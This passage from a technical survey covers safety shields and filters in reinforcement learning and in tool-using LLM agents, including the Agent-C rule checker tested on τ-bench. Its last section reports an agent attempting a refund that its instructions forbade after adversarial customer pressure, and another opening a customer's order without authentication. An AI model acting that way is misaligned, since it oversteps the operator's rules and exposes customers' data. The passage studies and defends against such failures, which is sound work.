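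The proof of part 1 is an induction: the run starts in Ω*, and every filtered action keeps it there. Part 2 holds because the filtered environment is itself a decision problem of the required kind. For part 3, compare the equations for the best achievable value V. In the filtered environment,

V(s) = max over all actions a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. For an agent restricted to safe actions,

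V(s) = max over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ].

As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so both equations take the maximum over the same numbers. With discounting, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal. Running the learned policy through the filter then produces the same actions and rewards in the real environment as in training.

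Cell A1 of the grid gives a numerical example of the step. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the wood once it has the axe, γ is 0.9, and the filter replaces an unsafe move in A1 with a move south.

| Proposed move | Executed move | Best value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| north | north, into the wall | 0.59 |
| south | south | 0.66 |
| west | west, into the wall | 0.59 |
| east | south | 0.66 |

Deleting the last row leaves the maximum at 0.66. It would also stay there if the filter replaced east with north.

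The safety result covers every policy, including one reused without further training, but the optimality result covers only policies that are nearly optimal for the new reward in the filtered environment. Getting such a policy usually takes training. Without it, an old policy stays safe behind the filter but may get stuck, like the one in A1 that kept bumping into the wall.

As with a reward machine, the policy also needs the automaton's state as an input. Without it, the shield still prevents safety violations, but convergence and optimality are no longer guaranteed.

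Oh and colleagues conclude that engineers need to compute the filter only once for any number of task policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the failure set stay the same. They tested the theorem with a simulated car in two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a safe stop. It had no violations in five training runs per task, and the final return matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. This filter relies on a simulation that matches the world, which a benchmark supplies. Another filter, which relied on a learned value network, had violations, though fewer than unfiltered training.

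### Filters made of neural networks

According to Oh and colleagues, exact methods for computing a perfect filter become impractical at about six continuous dimensions. Engineers therefore have to learn the filter for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train one network to estimate the worst future harm after each action and another to correct the proposed action as little as possible. They apply Oh and colleagues' theorem to show that training behind a perfect filter would give the best safe policy. They note that their learned filter is only approximate, so the result is not a guarantee for the controller they deploy.

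The approximation has several sources. The harm estimate discounts the future, so it can differ from the true worst case even after perfect training. The network adds its own errors, and the correcting network only approximates the smallest safe correction.

Because of these errors, a filter's reliability can also depend on the policy behind it. The filter in *FAITH* learns from recorded states and from a mixture of recorded and random action proposals. The random proposals prepare it for unfamiliar actions, but the states come from runs of the policies in training. A policy for a new task may take the robot to states those runs never reached, where the filter's estimates may be poor.

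The filter can still be very useful. In a walking task near a protected region, the humanoid robot reached a safety rate of 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the return it had without the filter. When no action is safe, a case that the definition of a perfect filter leaves out, the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. After a strong push, for example, the robot stops trying to balance and falls away from the person beside it.

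### When the rule allows some risk

If every move carries a small risk, a shield that allows no risk blocks nearly everything, so designers instead set a limit ν above zero on the probability of a breach. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield can then no longer always be both strongly safe and strongly permissive. For any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield is both.

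Their example can be adapted to a rule against walking through wood. A coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room, and in each room it can walk through the wood or go round it. The probability of breaking the rule may be at most ν = 0.5. A policy that breaks the rule only in the left room, or only in the right, does so with probability 0.5 and is safe. A policy that breaks it in both rooms does so with probability 1 and is unsafe.

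Now the agent is in the left room and heads for the wood. The shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. If it blocks the move, it interferes with a safe policy. If it allows the move, it must block the corresponding move in the right room, which interferes with the other safe policy. Heck and colleagues describe several compromises, which work out as follows in this example.

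| Shield | Wood in the left room | Wood in the right room | Highest possible breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | allowed | allowed | 1 |
| Pessimistic | blocked | blocked | 0 |
| Saturated, one version | allowed | blocked | 0.5 |

The optimistic shield assumes that the policy takes the safest course on every path it did not follow, and adds up the extra risk along the observed path. Each room contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield never intervenes. It has strong permissiveness but only weak safety, meaning that at every point the choices so far are consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield assumes that the policy takes the most dangerous course on every path it did not follow. It has strong safety, but in the experiments it was no more permissive than a shield that requires certainty.

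A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. One environment can have many such shields, because the permitted risk can be divided among its parts in different ways. Heck and colleagues build these shields step by step from logged choices, adding a choice only if the whole shield stays safe, so the result depends on the order of the log. A shield built from the old task's log allocates the permitted risk to the old policy's choices. It remains safe when reused with a new policy, but may block choices that would have been just as safe to allow instead.

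A shield can be updated while the new policy runs, but Heck and colleagues prove that updating it after every step can let unsafe policies through. In the left room, the shield would add the left breach after checking that this addition alone is safe. In a run that goes right, it would add the right breach after the same check. Every update passes its check, yet the policy breaks the rule in every run. Updating between episodes avoids the problem.

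### Shields learned from samples

All these results assume that the transition probabilities are known. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and build the shield for the worst case consistent with the data. For each action in each state, they count how often each outcome occurred and compute a confidence interval for its probability. Suppose the intervals for 100 transitions must all hold with 95 per cent confidence, and the allowed 5 per cent error is divided equally among them. If 100 trials of a move produced no slip, the slip probability may still be as high as 8 per cent. After 10,000 trials without a slip, the upper limit is about 0.08 per cent.

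The designer gives a safety formula in LTL and a permitted probability p of violating it. The shield's memory consists of the automaton's state and a remaining violation budget, which starts at p. With each move, the agent also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if

worst-case expected next budget ≤ current budget,

and no state may get a budget below the estimated lowest risk from there. Suppose the current budget is 0.02, and a move leads to ice with a probability of at most 0.1. From the ice, the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. Reserving 0.1 for that outcome uses up 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the agent can assign the dry outcome a budget of about 0.011.

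Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a shield sound if every policy that complies with it satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − p, under all transition probabilities in the intervals. They call it optimal if, for every safe policy, some compliant policy earns at least as much reward, up to a small ε. They prove that their shield is sound and, under further assumptions, approximately optimal.

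This is consistent with the two-room result, because the agent must split its budget of 0.5 before the coin toss, for example into 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. The split gives the shield the information about the other room that it lacked before. However, the policy must now supply budgets as well as actions. A policy from an older task doesn't supply budgets, so zero-shot reuse requires an added rule for splitting them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic for this in their own training.

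The statistical guarantee suits reuse well because, if the intervals contain the true probabilities, the shield is sound for every compliant policy at once. The 5 per cent chance of a bad model therefore does not grow with the number of policies. But if the designer resets the violation budget for each task, the budgets add up, as the risks of successive skills do.

Samples alone cannot show that an event is impossible, however many there are. The method therefore requires information about which transitions can occur, or at least a lower limit on their probabilities. A rule that allows no risk requires the same kind of information.

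In tests on three simulated environments, shields built from simple frequency estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, but earned less reward until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman with too few samples, no robust shield could be built. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proofs are better evidence of safety than the measured rates.

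### Proofs with unknown quantities

A shield can also become less cautious as the agent learns about its surroundings. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) has an expert prove safety once, before deployment, for a model with unknown quantities. The shield uses bounds on these quantities, which the system tightens with measurements while it runs.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. At speed v and with a guaranteed braking rate b, it needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second, it needs 400 metres if the guaranteed rate is 0.5 metres per second squared. If measurements then establish a rate of 0.8, it needs only 250 metres, so the shield lets it accelerate for longer. The proof must show that any state already counted as safe remains safe as knowledge improves.

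Because the measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system deducts this chance from a total safety budget, typically about one in a million, and skips the update if too little is left. The component that decides how to use the measurements must not have access to their values, since it could otherwise pick the most favourable ones. The system also must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

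The guarantee covers any driving policy, whatever its reward, as long as the unknown quantities do not change. If the next task adds heavy freight and the brakes act more weakly, the learned bounds are no longer valid. The operator then has to discard them and return to the cautious bounds, although the record of past events often has to be kept when the task changes. The switch should preferably happen while the train is standing far from any stopping point, because under the learned bounds it may have come closer to one than the cautious bounds allow.

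### Safe and stuck

A shield can enforce its rule and still make a new task impossible. For example, if the agent's task is F wood on a map without an axe, the shield for ¬wood W axe blocks the wood forever, so every run satisfies the rule but fails the task. Training cannot fix this, because the new task and the old rule contradict each other on this map.

Deadlines can deal with a milder case, in which the agent could make progress but doesn't. "Reach the axe within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a breach is evident after 60 seconds, and a filter can enforce it. Yüksel and colleagues compute a time margin,

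time left − worst-case distance / guaranteed speed,

and correct the agent's movement so that this margin does not fall below zero. If the axe is 12 metres away and the agent can count on 1 metre per second, it has 48 seconds to do as it likes before it must set off. The method assumes an agent that can move in any direction, with known limits on its speed and on disturbances. It also needs a feasible task, so it cannot produce an axe where there is none.

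Two rules can also contradict each other. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mine pump. One rule requires the pump to run in the next step if the water is high. The other requires it to be off in the next step if there is methane, which could explode. A shield can enforce either rule alone, but not both when high water and methane coincide. A designer who gets a new rule therefore cannot simply run a second shield beside the old one, because there may be no action that both shields allow.

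The original specification of the pump avoids this with an assumption that high water and methane never coincide. It is written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL with the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

If the environment breaks an assumption, the system no longer has to do anything more to satisfy the formula, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor for the assumptions and a repair procedure. When an assumption fails, the procedure weakens it just enough to allow what happened, then checks whether some strategy can still meet all the guarantees. If none can, it weakens the guarantees too. For the pump, it changes the water rule so that the pump has to run only when there is no methane.

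The repaired specification provably has a winning strategy, is consistent with the observed run, and has assumptions and guarantees no stronger than the old ones. The new winning region contains the current state, so the agent can continue. The shield also keeps the agent out of states in which its long-term goals become impossible, but it does not force the agent to pursue those goals.

The table shows results for the pump after training under the original assumption. In the evaluation, high water and methane could occur together. Rewards closer to zero are better.

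| Method | Runs that met the rules in training | Runs that met the rules in evaluation | Evaluation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning, no shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Deep Q-learning, fixed shield for both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Deep Q-learning, adaptive shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| CPO, limit on expected cost | 100% | 1% | −780 |
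| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 100% | 1% | −691 |

The last two methods learned to obey the rules but broke them almost every time once the situation changed. In the other test, the video game Seaquest, a submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. Both methods always kept enough oxygen, but they earned only 20 to 22 points, compared with 59 for the adaptive shield. A fixed shield built from the original oxygen model nearly always failed.

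The perfect scores measure compliance with the repaired rules, not the original ones. The adaptive shield never broke the weakened water rule, which no longer applies when there is methane. That repair is sensible for a mine, but on the map without an axe, a similar repair might let the agent take wood, which could be exactly what the rule was meant to prevent. In Seaquest, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach some of the submarine's target locations. A designer has to decide in advance which rules a repair may weaken.

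### When the rule itself changes

A new safety formula normally requires a new shield, unless the shield takes the rule as an input. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) train a filter that takes a picture of a situation to avoid. Given a picture of sweets in a certain part of a table, for example, the filter keeps a robot arm from sweeping things into that area. The user can supply a different picture without retraining the filter.

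Training takes place inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's camera images will change with its actions. The program picks random images from the recorded data, treats each as the forbidden situation and learns how close the robot would come to it even if it tried to stay away. A similarity threshold determines how much resemblance counts as a violation. The user chooses this threshold from labelled examples, using a statistical method that recognises at least a chosen share of true violations.

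This statistical guarantee covers only the recognition of a forbidden situation, not the prediction of whether the robot can still avoid one. Agrawal and colleagues assume that errors in that prediction are small. In a simulated driving task, they started the car in 250 states from which it could avoid the forbidden region. The fallback policy of their filter, which takes the rule as an input, avoided the region in 92.4 per cent of cases, compared with 90.8 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed region. Making the rule an input therefore did not measurably worsen performance, but the two filters failed in 19 and 23 cases respectively, whereas a perfect filter would have failed in none.

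The method adapts only to images that the world model saw in training. An image also describes a situation, not an order of events. An automaton could supply the order by selecting which image to use at each stage, such as "wood" while the agent waits for the axe and none afterwards. If a later stage forbids a different situation, the agent may already be too close to avoid it when the image changes, unless the designer planned for all the stages together.

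## Experiments on removing the shield after training

A shield protects a run only while it is switched on, but a designer may want to remove it because nobody has a model of the next task's environment, the calculation is too slow for the robot, or the shield is so cautious that the agent gets little done. The policy could work on a new task without the shield if it had learned the constraint while training with it, but most experiments suggest that a shield by itself does not teach the constraint.

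### Why a blocked action can look harmless

On the icy grid, one filter replaces an unsafe move east in cell A1 with a move south. During training, proposing either move leads to the same cell and the same reward, so the agent learns the same value, 0.66, for both and has no reason to prefer south. An agent that settles on east does well throughout training, but without the filter its first move takes it onto the ice. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) calls this effect "action aliasing" and points out that some common algorithms then overrate unsafe actions.

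A shield that offers a list of allowed moves causes a different problem. The agent never tries east, so a table of values keeps its starting value for that move. Suppose every value starts at 0. If the agent earns a reward only at the wood, the value of south rises to 0.66 and the agent prefers south even without the shield. If the agent instead loses one point for every move, the value of south falls below 0 and the agent prefers east once the shield is gone. A neural network has no separate entry for each move, so its estimate for east depends on what it learned in similar cells, where moving east may have been fine.

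The shield also keeps dangerous states out of the training data. On the grid, the agent never stands in A2 without the axe, so it never practices leaving the ice, although moving south would usually work.

### Snake with and without its shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of removing the shield after training in a two-player version of the video game Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. The safety rule is the LTL formula G ¬collision, which forbids the agent's snake from running into the other snake or itself.

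While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each exit from the next crossing. The calculation covers about the next 15 steps and uses a model of the opponent's behaviour. Like TempestPy's shields, this one blocks exits whose risk exceeds a threshold, here 1 per cent.

Könighofer and colleagues trained a deep Q-learning agent for 270,000 steps, either without a shield or with one of three kinds. The plain shield only blocked exits. Two "informed" shields also subtracted 100 points for each blocked exit, the same penalty as for losing a game. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained policy won. The rewards encouraged this agent to cut off the other snake, which brings the two close together.

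| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| none | 870 | 913 |
| plain, 1% limit | 698 | 906 |
| informed, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| informed, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

All the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one during training, but they won fewer games than it did once the shield was removed. The gap between 870 and 776 wins is far too large to be due to chance in the games. It could still partly reflect luck in training, since Könighofer and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs. With a shield, the four policies won between 906 and 925 games, and chance alone could produce differences of that size.

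Win counts don't directly measure violations, because a snake can also lose when its opponent finishes its apples first. With the shield on, this was the only way to lose. Separate collision counts for play without a shield confirm that the policies trained behind a shield crashed more often. A second agent, which earned nothing extra for cutting off its opponent, showed the same pattern, although the informed shield with the 1 per cent limit reduced its crashes considerably compared with the other shields.

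A penalty of 100 points did not teach the agent to avoid the blocked exits. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. It falls on a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later, not on the move that causes one, and this may make the purpose of the rule harder to learn. Another likely reason is that an informed shield penalises a bad exit but never lets the agent take it, so the agent gets no practice in the situation that follows.

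Many designers penalise the policy for actions that the shield corrects. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) does this for rules in co-safe LTL, using a shield that relies on a learned model of the environment, and predicts that the shield will intervene less over time. However, a low rate of intervention is weak evidence that the policy is safe without the shield. If the shield corrects one move in a hundred and every correction prevents a crash, the same policy without the shield will crash in about 63 per cent of 100-move games.

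### Fading the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) report an apparently opposite result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, where agents stayed almost entirely safe after the shield was removed. The experiments used six small grid worlds in which the agent has incomplete information about its situation. In one, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In another, an agent with a limited range of vision must reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The rules are reach-avoid specifications, which require the agent never to enter certain states and to reach a goal with probability 1.

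The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm. In two of the four settings, Carr and colleagues kept the shield fully on for only the first 1,000 episodes. They then switched it off at once in one setting, and in the other applied it at random with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations over the 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. Each episode can contain at most one violation.

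| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The final violation rate was about 20 per cent without a shield, 10 per cent when the shield was switched off suddenly and 0.1 per cent when it was faded out gradually. While the shield fades, the agent sometimes carries out a forbidden action and receives the negative reward for it. The rest of the time, the shield keeps the episode going, so the agent still reaches the goal often enough to learn the task.

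These results fit the Snake experiment better than they first appear to. Könighofer and colleagues tested their policies without a shield but did not let them learn from those games, whereas Carr and colleagues kept training their agents for up to 4,000 episodes as the shield faded or after it was gone. After the sudden switch-off, the agents broke the rule in almost half of those episodes, so they had many chances to learn from the consequences.

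The unshielded agents in the two studies are also hard to compare. In Snake, the agent earns points for apples frequently and learns to play well without a shield. In the grid worlds, rewards are rare and the agent often cannot tell where it is. In one of these worlds, a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. In another, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner and never approach the goal. An agent that has not learned the task is a weak baseline, which helps to explain why even switching the shield off suddenly led to fewer violations than training without one.

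Fading out the shield led to 27 violations on average in these worlds. Carr and colleagues recommend it where a shield is too cautious and entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical. Their agents also kept part of the model, since in the switching tests a separate program continued to work out which states the agent could be in and passed this information to the policy. Fading out a shield on a new task involves fine-tuning the policy there, so the method does not make zero-shot reuse safe.

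He et al. instead leave the shield off at first and switch it on once the learned model stops improving, because a shield with a poor model may label every state unsafe and stop the agent from exploring. Early in training, their agent therefore experiences violations directly.

### Using the filter as a teacher

A policy can also learn from the filter without breaking the rule during training, if the filter supplies the safe action when the policy would otherwise get it wrong. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, observe that a policy trained behind a filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee. They train a network to imitate an expert controller that drives a simulated racing car. After each imitation step, the program takes up to eight safety steps. In each safety step, the filter finds the safe action closest to the network's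 current one, and training moves the network towards it.

The expert is fast, but without a filter it broke the track limits in 31 of 120 episodes. With a filter, it never broke them, and its average lap time rose from 5.17 to 5.22 seconds. The table shows how often the trained networks broke the limits when they drove without a filter.

| Training method | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| Imitate the expert | 15.3% |
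| Imitate the filtered expert | 6.7% |
| Imitate, with a penalty for unsafe actions (best weight) | 5.8% |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% |

The network that imitated the filtered expert was trained only on safe actions, but it still went outside the limits in one episode out of fifteen. Small errors take it to places where the filtered expert never drove, so it has no examples to follow there. The interleaved method had far fewer violations without slower laps, but the results varied between networks. Of six trained networks, four had no violations in 120 episodes each, one had two and one had five.

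Cao and Borrelli prove that under idealised conditions the network's actions approach the safe set in all the training states. The racing task does not meet these conditions, mainly because the filter has to correct the network in only 6 to 7.5 per cent of states, and most of each safety update changes the network's behaviour in other states. They attribute the improvement to the training data instead. During training the network drives and the expert shows what it would have done in each state the network reaches, so a safer network collects safer examples. An ordinary imitator retrained on data from an interleaved run had violations in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for one retrained on data from an ordinary run. They still describe a filter at run time as a sensible fallback.

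#### A filter for a team of robots

Gadipudi and colleagues have a practical reason to remove their filter. The filter prevents collisions between robots that cross the same arena, but it requires every robot's position and intended action at once. For 20 robots, one calculation takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control steps. A trained policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and uses only what that robot can sense nearby.

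Their method uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from actions the robots carried out, to avoid overrating blocked actions. To fill in the missing states, it generates situations in which robots are close to an obstacle or to each other, uses the filter to find the right action, and trains the policy to imitate it. This distillation step doesn't require the robots to act in the environment, so training stays free of collisions.

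Removing one component at a time shows what each contributes. The table gives results for robots that control their acceleration and run without a filter, and each value is based on 300 episodes. The policies were trained with three robots and four obstacles, and the last two columns give their results with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
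|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| IQL and distillation | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

SAC's 98.3 per cent collision rate is the clearest evidence that a policy can depend completely on its filter. Learning only from safe actions reduced collisions to 8 per cent, close to the 6.7 per cent for the network that imitated the filtered racing expert. This improvement disappeared with more robots. Distillation helped most on unfamiliar scenes. In the tests with 16 robots, the version with the fewest collisions also reached the fewest goals.

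Gadipudi and colleagues also tested CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains the policy with the same filter and adds rewards for safe behaviour and penalties for interventions. With a single robot, it did about as well as distillation. With three robots that controlled their acceleration and sensed only their surroundings, collisions occurred in 23 to 44 per cent of episodes, so penalising interventions was not enough, as in Snake.

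The distilled policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all the training scenes, with 300 episodes in each of six settings. With that sample size, the true collision rate in any one setting could be as high as 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Policies that received the whole scene as input collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the hardest setting. A policy with local sensing that was trained with three robots had no collisions when run with up to eight, but it collided in 3.3 per cent of episodes with 20 robots in random layouts.

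A proof links these results to the training error. Let h be a robot's distance from an obstacle minus the distance it is supposed to keep, which includes a safety margin. The filter requires that h shrink no faster than αh per second. If the policy exceeds this limit by at most ν at every step, then for robots that set their velocity directly

h ≥ −ν/α

at all times, so errors do not build up. With the values in the paper, α = 3 and a margin of 7.5 centimetres, a robot cannot hit an obstacle as long as ν stays below 22.5 centimetres per second.

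The training error limits ν only in the invented situations. To get a collision probability for real use, the proof assumes that these situations cover the ones the robots will meet. A new task can break this assumption without changing the training error. In an example from Gadipudi and colleagues, policies for robots that set their velocity directly typically exceeded the limit by 5 centimetres per second with five robots, and 0.7 per cent of episodes had a collision. With 16 robots, the same policies exceeded the limit by 17 centimetres per second, and 16.3 per cent of episodes had a collision.

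### Keeping the filter on

Adding a filter to a trained policy can also take the policy into unfamiliar states. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models learned from human demonstrations, without a filter. In the tests, a robot arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path.

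The table shows the share of 20 runs in which the arm completed the task. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. The varied demonstrations show people reaching the goal by curved or sideways routes, with no obstacle in the way.

| Model and task | Usual demonstrations, no filter | Usual demonstrations, filter | Varied demonstrations, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
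| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

In three of the four cases, the filter made the arm safe but less successful. After a correction, the arm is in a position that no demonstration covered, so the model's next actions are unreliable. More varied demonstrations solve much of this problem without requiring more data.

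When Huang and colleagues removed the filter in the sponge task, the π0.5 model trained on varied demonstrations avoided the obstacle in 80 per cent of runs, and in 50 per cent when the obstacles differed from those in the training data. A version trained on demonstrations of people steering around obstacles avoided them in 65 and 35 per cent of runs. With 20 runs each, these figures do not establish which kind of demonstration is safer, but both versions clearly needed the filter.

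In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend using the same filter during and after training. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots try to reach each other's touchdown line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They train a filter first, then train the playing policy with the filter active. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, and Wu, Yang and colleagues extend this theorem to such games.

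The robot that Wu and colleagues trained with a safety filter won 76.5 per cent of its games and stayed safe in 90.0 per cent of them. The filter is a neural network, so it does not prevent every violation. For four other methods trained without the filter, adding it only for the final games improved safety by up to 22 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7 points and stayed far below 76.5 per cent. In a version of the game with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter late reduced one method's win rate from 68 to 46 per cent. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupts them often.

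In Snake, by contrast, the policy trained without a shield won about as often as the others once it had a shield. The Snake shield only removes an exit at a crossing and lets the agent choose among the rest, while the robot's filter can change the commands to 12 leg joints 50 times a second. Adding a filter after training may therefore harm a policy that controls a robot's body more than one that picks from a short list of moves.

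Wu and colleagues do not test their policies with the filter off, so it is unclear from their results whether the robots learned the constraint or only learned to work with the filter.

### A new task without the shield

None of these experiments removes a shield that enforced an ordering rule.

| Study | Safety rule | Policy tested alone? | Other changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Könighofer and colleagues | LTL: never collide | yes | none |
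| Carr and colleagues | reach-avoid | yes, after further training | none |
| Cao and Borrelli | track and heading limits | yes | starting positions |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | minimum distances | yes | number of robots, layout |
| Huang and colleagues | distance from an obstacle | yes, in one test | obstacles |
| Wu and colleagues | no falls, exits or collisions | no | opponents |

Apart from the requirement to reach a goal, all six rules forbid certain states at all times. None forbids an event only until another has happened, even though Könighofer and colleagues write their rule as a temporal formula and reach-avoid specifications are a special case of temporal logic.

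An ordering rule would make the shield harder to remove. The policy would still need the automaton's state as an input, so the labelling function and the automaton would have to keep running after the shield is gone. Distillation would need invented situations that pair each position with each automaton state, including the states for formulas the agent has not yet received.

These studies also keep the task the same when they test a policy alone. Huang and colleagues come closest to changing it. They trained a model on ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task and obstacle-avoiding demonstrations of the sponge task. It completed the drawer task safely in 65 per cent of runs, compared with 5 per cent for a model trained only on ordinary demonstrations. But the first model had seen the drawer task in training, and the filter was evidently on during the test, since the second model had never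 completed that task safely without it.

The combined test is therefore missing. It would train a policy behind a shield that enforces an ordering rule, then remove the shield and give the policy a new formula containing the same rule. SpecRLBench reports violation rates on unseen formulas, but only for policies trained without a shield. A useful experiment would train agents with and without a shield on the same formulas, freeze the policies, and run each on old and new formulas with the shield on and off. It could then separate violations caused by the new formula from those caused by the missing shield, and show whether the two together are worse than either alone.

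## Evidence from language-model agents that must follow ordering rules

Software agents built on large language models provide much of the evidence about ordering rules that is missing from the robot experiments. Such an agent receives a request, for example from a customer who wants to return a camera, and a list of tools, functions such as "look up a customer by email" or "open an order". The model calls tools one after another until it has handled the request. One trained model handles every task, and it usually receives a company's rules for the first time when the company deploys it, so each new set of rules is a case of zero-shot reuse.

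A typical rule is "authenticate the customer before opening an order". If each tool call counts as one step of a trace, this rule is ¬open W auth, the safety part of a hard order. A company can put the rule in the model's written instructions, which resembles giving a policy a formula as input. It can also have a separate program check each call before the call runs, as a shield does.

### How Agent-C checks a call

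Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced Agent-C, a program that checks every proposed tool call against the history of the run. Designers write the rules in a small language with these expressions:

- Before(P, P′): every call to tool P needs an earlier call to P′.
- After(P, P′): every call to P needs a later call to P′.
- Seq(P, P′): the run must contain a call to P and, later, a call to P′.
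- Forall(P) and Exists(P): every call to P, or at least one, must have certain arguments.

"Before" works like weak until, since the rule holds even if neither tool runs. It can also include conditions on the arguments of both calls, the earlier call's output, and stored data such as an order's owner. Plain LTL would need separate propositions for every order number.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and passes the history and the rules to a constraint solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a set of logical conditions true together. The solver looks for a continuation of the run that satisfies all the rules. If one exists, the call runs. A monitor uses the same test to reach a "violated" verdict, but Agent-C applies it before the step instead of after it.

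If no continuation exists, Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, Agent-C can return to the start of the tool's name and make the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers do not expose all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C resends the whole prompt to their models. After a set number of failures, it records an error message, which the model can read at its next step.

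Kamath and colleagues prove that if a history can still be extended to satisfy the rules, this remains true after any call that Agent-C allows. As with a shield, the proof requires no assumptions about the model. It does not guarantee that the agent will make every call the rules require. If the model tries to finish while an "After" rule still requires a call, Agent-C can only end the run with an error status.

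#### Opening an order

In one test case, a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a camera from order W8855135. An agent protected by DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call against written rules, opened the order and disclosed its details without first authenticating the customer. Agent-C's version of the rule allows an agent to open an order only after a lookup by email has succeeded and returned that order's owner. The table applies this rule to Sofia Li's case and to an attempt to open someone else's order.

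| Proposed call | Relevant history | Result |
|---|---|---|
| open order W8855135 | no lookup yet | blocked |
| look up the customer by email | none needed | runs, returns Sofia Li's ID |
| open order W8855135 | the lookup returned the order's owner | runs |
| open another customer's order | the lookup returned a different ID | blocked |

The rule in the last row shows a benefit of referring to data. It needs no restart, unlike the earlier rule about washing hands before touching a patient, because authenticating one customer does not give access to another customer's order.

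### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark where the agent works in customer service and another language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the rules forbid.

Without enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the rules in 77.4 per cent of runs and GPT-5 in 83.7 per cent. With Agent-C, both figures rose to 100 per cent. The gap between the models without enforcement comes from the adversarial tasks, since both followed all the rules in about 86 per cent of runs on the ordinary ones. Claude followed the rules in 4 of the 17 adversarial shop tasks. In one of these tasks, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account, and Claude tried to make the refund although its instructions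 prohibited it.

The theorem implies perfect conformance if the program has no bugs and the scoring uses the same rules, so task success is the more informative figure.

| Model and domain | Conformance without enforcement | Success without enforcement | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
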